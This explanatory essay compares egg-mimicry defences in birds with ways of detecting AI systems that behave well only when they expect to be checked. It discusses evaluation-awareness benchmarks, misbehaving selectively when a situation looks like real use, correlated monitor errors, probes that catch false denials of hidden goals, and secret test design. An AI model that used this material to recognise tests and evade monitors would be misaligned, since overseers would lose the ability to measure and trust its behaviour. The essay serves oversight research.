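In his 2006 study, Lahti tested whether the birds had also lost their ability to recognise foreign eggs. In almost 400 trials, he swapped eggs between nests on both islands and at sites in The Gambia and South Africa. When the foreign egg differed visibly from the host's, Gambian weavers rejected it 55% of the time and Hispaniolan weavers only 15%. The rates for South Africa and Mauritius were 65% and 55%, a difference that could be due to chance.

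Lahti looked for unusual eggs on the islands, took South African eggs to Mauritius, and painted some Hispaniolan eggs in colours that no longer occur there, to separate the effect of eggs looking more alike from any loss of recognition. He also compared each foreign egg with the most similar egg in the host's clutch, which partly corrected for the greater variation within island clutches. After these adjustments, the island birds and their African relatives did not differ significantly in how readily they rejected an egg that differed from their own by a given amount.

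The weavers had therefore kept the ability to tell their own eggs from foreign ones but lost much of the variety in egg appearance that made it useful. Lahti suggests this happened because pigment always affects the egg, while a bird that never finds a foreign egg may never use her ability to reject one. An unused ability may do little harm, so selection against it would be weak. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes*, report a similar result for another introduced bird, the red-billed leiothrix.

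The decline in variety doesn't prove that varied eggs put birds at a disadvantage. The few birds that founded each island population may have carried only some of the African egg colours. Consistency within clutches could have declined simply because cuckoos no longer killed the broods of females with uneven eggs.

The direction of the colour change is better evidence that varied eggs have a drawback. Lahti (2008), in *Population Differentiation and Rapid Evolution of Egg Color*, found that both island populations had evolved more intense blue-green eggs than their African source populations. He proposes that the blue-green pigment protects embryos from sunlight. The two African populations also fit this idea, because the one in the sunnier climate lays more intensely blue-green eggs. If each of these three comparisons were equally likely to go either way, all three would fit the prediction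 one time in eight. The comparisons support the idea that varied eggs give up some protection from the sun, but they can't show how much.

Checking eggs also puts a weaver's own clutch at risk. Across all four populations, weavers that rejected a foreign egg also lost one of their own in 22 of 146 nests (15%). The rate was 41% in The Gambia and 6% on Hispaniola. All but one of the birds that rejected their own egg also rejected the foreign one, so many of these losses may have been accidents during removal rather than failures of recognition. Lahti suggests that nests built to keep cuckoos out, for example with longer or narrower entrances, may make it harder to remove an egg cleanly.

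Lahti expects that if diederik cuckoos reached Hispaniola now, the weavers there would reject fewer of their eggs than African weavers do. Selection would probably favour unusual and consistent eggs again, but restoring the lost signatures would take generations.

### Randomised computers

Engineers can sometimes avoid these costs by choosing which details to vary. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) argued that computer security had overlooked the benefits of diversity. They noted that diversity makes living things more robust, while computers are notably alike. They discussed ways to randomise software without changing what a program is specified to do, whereas an egg's colour may affect how well the embryo survives. A computer can also store an exact record of its random details, so it avoids the prinia's problem of repeating a complicated design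 on every egg.

One later form of this idea, address-space randomisation, places parts of a system at random locations in memory to protect against buffer overflow attacks, which exploit programs that write more data than they have reserved space for. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) found in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* that it gave only limited protection on 32-bit systems because too few bits were available to randomise. With b random bits there are 2ᵇ possible arrangements, so a system with too few bits is like a host population with too few types of egg.

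## What does this suggest for detecting disguised misbehaviour by AI systems?

Developers test large language models before release, and some monitor them in real use. A model that behaved well whenever it expected to be checked, and badly at other times, could pass every test and still do harm. Its disguise would only have to fool whoever was checking, just as a cuckoo finch's egg only has to fool the host bird.

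The comparison is an inference, because the bird and insect studies above are not about AI and the AI studies below do not rely on the biology. Egg signatures can suggest checks worth trying, but only evidence from AI systems can show whether those checks work.

### Matching the parts

The mimic in this comparison is a model that behaves acceptably where it predicts scrutiny. The template is a record of known honest behaviour, such as the steps the model takes on ordinary tasks where cheating has no benefit. The signature is whatever the model can't predict about a check. For example, it might be unable to predict which conversations are tests or which of its actions a monitor will examine.

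The signature is the part of the comparison that fits least well. A prinia's signature is on her own eggs, and a finch has to copy it. A developer has no equivalent of those eggs, because the model produces both the honest and the dishonest actions. The unpredictability has to be in the developer's tests, which are easier to change than a prinia's signature because the developer can pick new ones at random.

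A developer's template is also less secure than a prinia's. A prinia normally learns from eggs she laid herself, but a developer can't be sure that its examples of honest behaviour are honest, because a well-disguised model would produce examples that look the same. Young wasps have a similar problem if they learn their nest's odour after a parasite has left its own hydrocarbons there.

A model that misbehaves in real use may also behave well during a test, and then even a perfect judge of its behaviour would find nothing to reject. A test therefore works only if the model can't reliably tell that it is being tested. A prinia doesn't face this problem, because a finch's egg is foreign whether or not the bird looks at it closely. Monitoring real use avoids the problem because the misbehaviour happens there, but the monitor still has to notice it.

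### A disguise that can change on sight

A cuckoo finch's egg has a fixed appearance before the host sees it, whereas a model can read its instructions, the user's messages and the files in front of it, and then adjust its behaviour. This is the largest difference between the two cases, because varied checks protect defenders only if the mimic's disguise is fixed before it meets them. A model is more like the parasitic wasps that take on a colony's odour after they arrive, although it needs seconds instead of weeks.

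Varying the content of tests therefore helps little if they all share features that reveal they are tests. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 tests, each about a different invented company and each giving the model one tempting opportunity to cheat. A model that behaves carefully in tidy stories with one obvious temptation would behave carefully in all of them, whatever the company, so the 1,000 tests amount to one test.

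### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language models can tell evaluations from real use. The models classified 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Some were ordinary chats, and in others a model used tools to carry out a task.

After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about the transcript's origin. One was whether the requester seemed to already know what a good response would look like, and another was whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The most revealing questions differed between models, so the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose a set for each model.

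The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models in the study from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. All three companies have since announced newer models, which may recognise tests even more reliably.

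A model can exploit even an imperfect ability to tell tests from real use. Suppose it scores each situation on how much it looks like real use, and the scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of the same width. If the model misbehaves only when a situation scores higher than 99% of tests, it would misbehave at 1% of its opportunities in tests. In real use, it would misbehave at 28% of its opportunities with an AUROC of 0.89, and at 9% with an AUROC of 0.76. A developer who relied on the tests would therefore underestimate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 28 or 9.

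Running more tests would help if the model's mistakes were independent. If it had a 1% chance of mistaking each test for real use and misbehaving, it would misbehave at least once in 100 tests with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if the model always recognises tests built in a certain way, a developer who builds all 100 that way will see no misbehaviour. Developers therefore need to vary the features the model uses to recognise tests.

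These figures show what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, which seems reasonable as long as the models answered honestly. The real-use transcripts also came from public collections, which may not resemble the conversations any one company's model has with its users.

Some models notice tests without being prompted to. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

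A model may also register internally that it is being tested, without any mention of it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Using the models' internal activity, a simple classifier distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. The best evidence that it does comes from experiments, also cited by Li and colleagues, in which strengthening or removing the internal signals associated with test awareness changed the models' behaviour in ways that matter for safety.

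### Making tests look like ordinary use

Realistic tasks don't always make a test hard to recognise. GDPval, one of the benchmarks in EvalDetectBench, consists of tasks like those people do in their jobs, but its transcripts also contain explicit signs of an evaluation. GPT-5.4 tended to rely on the task itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often relied on the explicit signs.

Whether a model classifies a transcript as an evaluation can also depend on what it is asked. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of GDPval transcripts as evaluations when asked about the motive behind them, but more than 89% when asked where they came from. A developer who had asked only about motive would have concluded that the benchmark was well disguised.

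A more direct approach is to build tests from real conversations. According to Li and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2025 to remove the last reply from a real conversation and have another model write a new one, so that everything the model reads before it answers comes from real use. This suits single replies better than long tasks. Once the new model acts differently from the original, the developer has to simulate what happens next, and the simulation may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

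Earlier replies could also be a clue. Li and colleagues had six models judge how much real-use transcripts from the same six models looked like tests. The model that generated a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in these judgements, and all six judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Rewriting up to nine messages at the end of a conversation did not remove this effect.

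This should be less of a problem for a company that uses conversations with its own earlier models, since the style will be more familiar. Li and colleagues recommend using transcripts from the same family of models for this reason. But they did not test whether models recognise rebuilt conversations less often than ordinary benchmarks, so it is unclear how much this kind of realism helps.

### When does a second monitor help?

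In real use, a monitor has to notice misbehaviour among very many ordinary actions. Many monitors are language models that read another model's actions and score how suspicious they look. Adding a second monitor helps catch more misbehaviour only if the two make different errors.

Suppose that two monitors each miss a share q of cases, and that their misses have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both miss the same case is

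q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two monitors each miss 10% of cases and their misses are independent, 1% of cases get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, and the second monitor catches only 45% of the cases that the first one missed.

The table shows how often every monitor in a group misses the same case. The figures for three and five monitors assume that some cases are harder than others for every monitor, and that the chance of a miss follows a beta distribution across cases.

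| Monitors, each missing 10% | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 2.4% |

Five monitors with a correlation of 0.5 do worse together than two independent ones. Extra egg traits likewise help less when one trait predicts another. More monitors also raise more false alarms, so a developer who adds similar monitors may have more to investigate but catch little more misbehaviour.

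### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

There is good evidence that language models' errors overlap, though much of it comes from exam-style questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

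Their version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer, but the calculation is simple for yes-or-no decisions. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5, agree on 91% of them. Independent monitors would agree on 82%. The measure divides the extra agreement (0.09) by the most it could be (0.18), which gives 0.5, the same as the correlation.

Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of 130 models, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate experiment, nine models judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A monitor may therefore be a poor check on a model that resembles it, even if a different company made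 it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a different measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with one third for random choices among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

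Using different companies' models may not help much. On the smaller leaderboard, Kim and colleagues estimated that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often than other pairs. A one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with about five more points of agreement. On the larger leaderboard, though, the same-company difference was about seven points.

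The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question, so it doesn't estimate ρ in the formula above. If monitors only have to decide whether an action is suspicious, any two that miss the same suspicious action give the same wrong answer. Errors in the answer keys could also explain some of the agreement, because models that correctly answered a mislabelled question would appear to share a mistake.

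*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) studied a task closer to real monitoring, in which 24 open-weight models looked for hidden backdoors in computer programs. The main test set had 1,375 programs, including 172 with a backdoor, which passed the visible tests but failed on a hidden input. The models came from nine lineages, or groups that share the same original training.

The monitors' skill ranged from 0.028 to 0.803 on a measure that counts only performance at false-alarm rates of up to 10%, where random ranking scores 0.05. More skilled monitors agreed more with the others about which backdoored programs looked suspicious (rank correlation 0.84). Jha attributes this mostly to competent monitors finding the same real backdoors and weak monitors making different mistakes.

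Two monitors can therefore agree often without harm, for example because both catch every obvious backdoor. The important measure is how many cases they both miss at a false-alarm rate the developer can accept. In Jha's data, overall agreement between two monitors barely predicted how much combining them improved on the better one (rank correlation 0.05).

Mixing lineages had no detectable benefit either. When Jha compared partners of similar skill, those from a different lineage did slightly worse than those from the same one, by 0.008 on the same measure. Randomly reassigning the lineages usually produced differences of up to about 0.01 in either direction, so the result could easily be chance. But a large benefit would probably have shown up.

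An earlier study that Jha cites gave more support to using varied monitors. It tested 12 monitors built from one small model by varying the instructions and the training. Almost 95% of the varied groups of five detected more than a single call to a larger model at about the same cost. The two results are compatible, because combining monitors helped less in Jha's study when the monitors were already good. Jha's study has a single author and covers only isolated pieces of code. Its results also depended on which monitors were in the sample. A significant difference in agreement between same-lineage and mixed pairs disappeared when Jha added two more models.

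These results weaken the analogy with egg signatures. Prinias that lay different eggs have different templates, so a finch egg that fools one will often fail to fool another. Language models from different companies may have learned much the same idea of what honest work looks like, so they could all miss the same disguised misbehaviour. Ants from one colony tend to miss the same intruder for a similar reason, because they have all learned the same odour.

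### One better detector

A developer can also make a single detector better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its words. They used 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. Most came from existing datasets, to which they added a follow-up question, such as whether the previous answer was accurate, and a true or false reply.

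The researchers then tested the probes on models using tools to carry out tasks in simulated environments. In some runs, the instructions also included a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "No" and "Yes". A working probe should rate "No" as more suspicious once the side task has begun.

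For comparison, several language models read the same runs as text and scored how suspicious each step was. The monitors were Kimi K3, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and the model under test. They saw the tested model's messages and actions but not its private reasoning.

The probes' best AUROC in the SHADE-Arena environment was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. In a second environment, BashArena, one probe design scored 0.980 on runs by the model Qwen3.5-397B, compared with 0.976 for Claude Haiku 5.5. On runs by Kimi K3 it scored 0.991, compared with 0.978 for Kimi K3 monitoring itself. The differences were larger at the low false-alarm rates a developer would need. The table shows what share of steps each detector flagged in BashArena after the side task began. It covers one of the four probe designs and two of the text monitors, each with a threshold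 that flagged no more than 1% of innocent steps.

| Model under test | Probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | The model monitoring itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | none |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial monitors, because they or their providers refused some requests and the researchers counted each refusal as maximum suspicion. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 16% of the steps it received from the Qwen model in SHADE-Arena, so no threshold could keep its false alarms below the 1% limit. GPT-6.1 Sol missed the limit in BashArena because it gave too many innocent steps its maximum score. It met the limit on Kimi K3 in SHADE-Arena, where it flagged 65.1% of the steps, slightly more than the best probe (64.5%).

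The models in these runs followed instructions to pursue the side task, so the results don't show how well probes would detect misbehaviour that a model started by itself. The study does show that a probe can detect false denials that a text monitor can't. One model, trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company, denied having that goal. The probe separated these false denials from the model's true denials of other goals almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997), although nothing in the text showed which were false.

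But when the instructions described the customer as a free user, the model stopped promoting the company, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, a test that doesn't recreate the right situation could miss a hidden goal even when the developer can examine the model's internal activity.

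This study is mainly evidence for training one detector better, and doesn't show that a group of different detectors works better. Performance kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 examples to 153,000, but every set drew equally from all 28 families, so the comparison measures the effect of more data rather than more variety. Two of the probe designs average separate classifiers from six model layers. On Kimi K3 in SHADE-Arena, they did worse than the designs that read the layers together, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.94 compared with 0.98.

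A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that letting a good detector raise more false alarms can work better than adding a weaker detector. On the Qwen model in SHADE-Arena, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe missed 27% of steps and the model monitoring itself missed about 70%. If their misses were independent, about 19% of steps would get past both, but together they could raise false alarms on nearly 2% of innocent steps. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe alone would miss only 17%. Adding the weaker monitor would be better only if it were especially good at catching what the probe missed.

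In the terms used for birds, a probe is more like a shared test than a signature. It can work very well, but a model that learned to pass it could pass it wherever developers used it.

### Can anyone check a secret test?

Private, changing tests make results hard for outsiders to interpret. If a company reports that its model passed a test nobody else has seen, outsiders can't tell whether the test was hard, whether it had errors, or whether another model would have passed too. If the test changes every year, they also can't tell whether a higher score means a better model or an easier test.

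The studies above show how much outside checking depends on published material. Li and colleagues could test an earlier study's questions on other models because the questions were public, and found that they worked much less well on some models than on others. The second benchmark from the earlier monitoring study was never released, so Jha had to build a different one from the study's published data.

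A developer can pair a public test with withheld ones. Outsiders can examine and repeat the public test, while the withheld tests show whether a good score on it depends on familiarity. Hollinsworth and colleagues did something similar when they released their training data but tested their probes partly on private scenarios.

Suppose a model passes 98% of 200 public tests and 90% of 200 withheld tests of the same kind and difficulty. The eight-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer would have good reason to think the public score was too high.

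Finding no gap would be less informative. If the public and withheld tests share features that reveal they are tests, a model that recognises those features will behave well in both. New questions can catch a model that has memorised old answers, but not one that recognises the format. The withheld tests should therefore come from different authors, use different tools or start from real conversations.

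Withholding a test also keeps it only partly private, because training a model on the test's results gives the model information about the test even if nobody publishes it. A developer would need to keep some tests out of training altogether and replace any whose results had influenced training.

Outside auditors could run the withheld tests and check them for errors, which would answer much of the objection. The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each test in advance and release the test after retiring it. Anyone could then confirm that the developer had not changed it in the meantime. Reusing some tests each year would make scores easier to compare over time, but those tests would be more likely to leak.

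The reply seems stronger than the objection for tests whose main risk is that a model has seen them before. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditors until the tests became public, and the withheld set would have to be large. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, a developer needs about 300 independent tests for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If a single failure could be catastrophic, even 300 clean results would not be reassuring enough.
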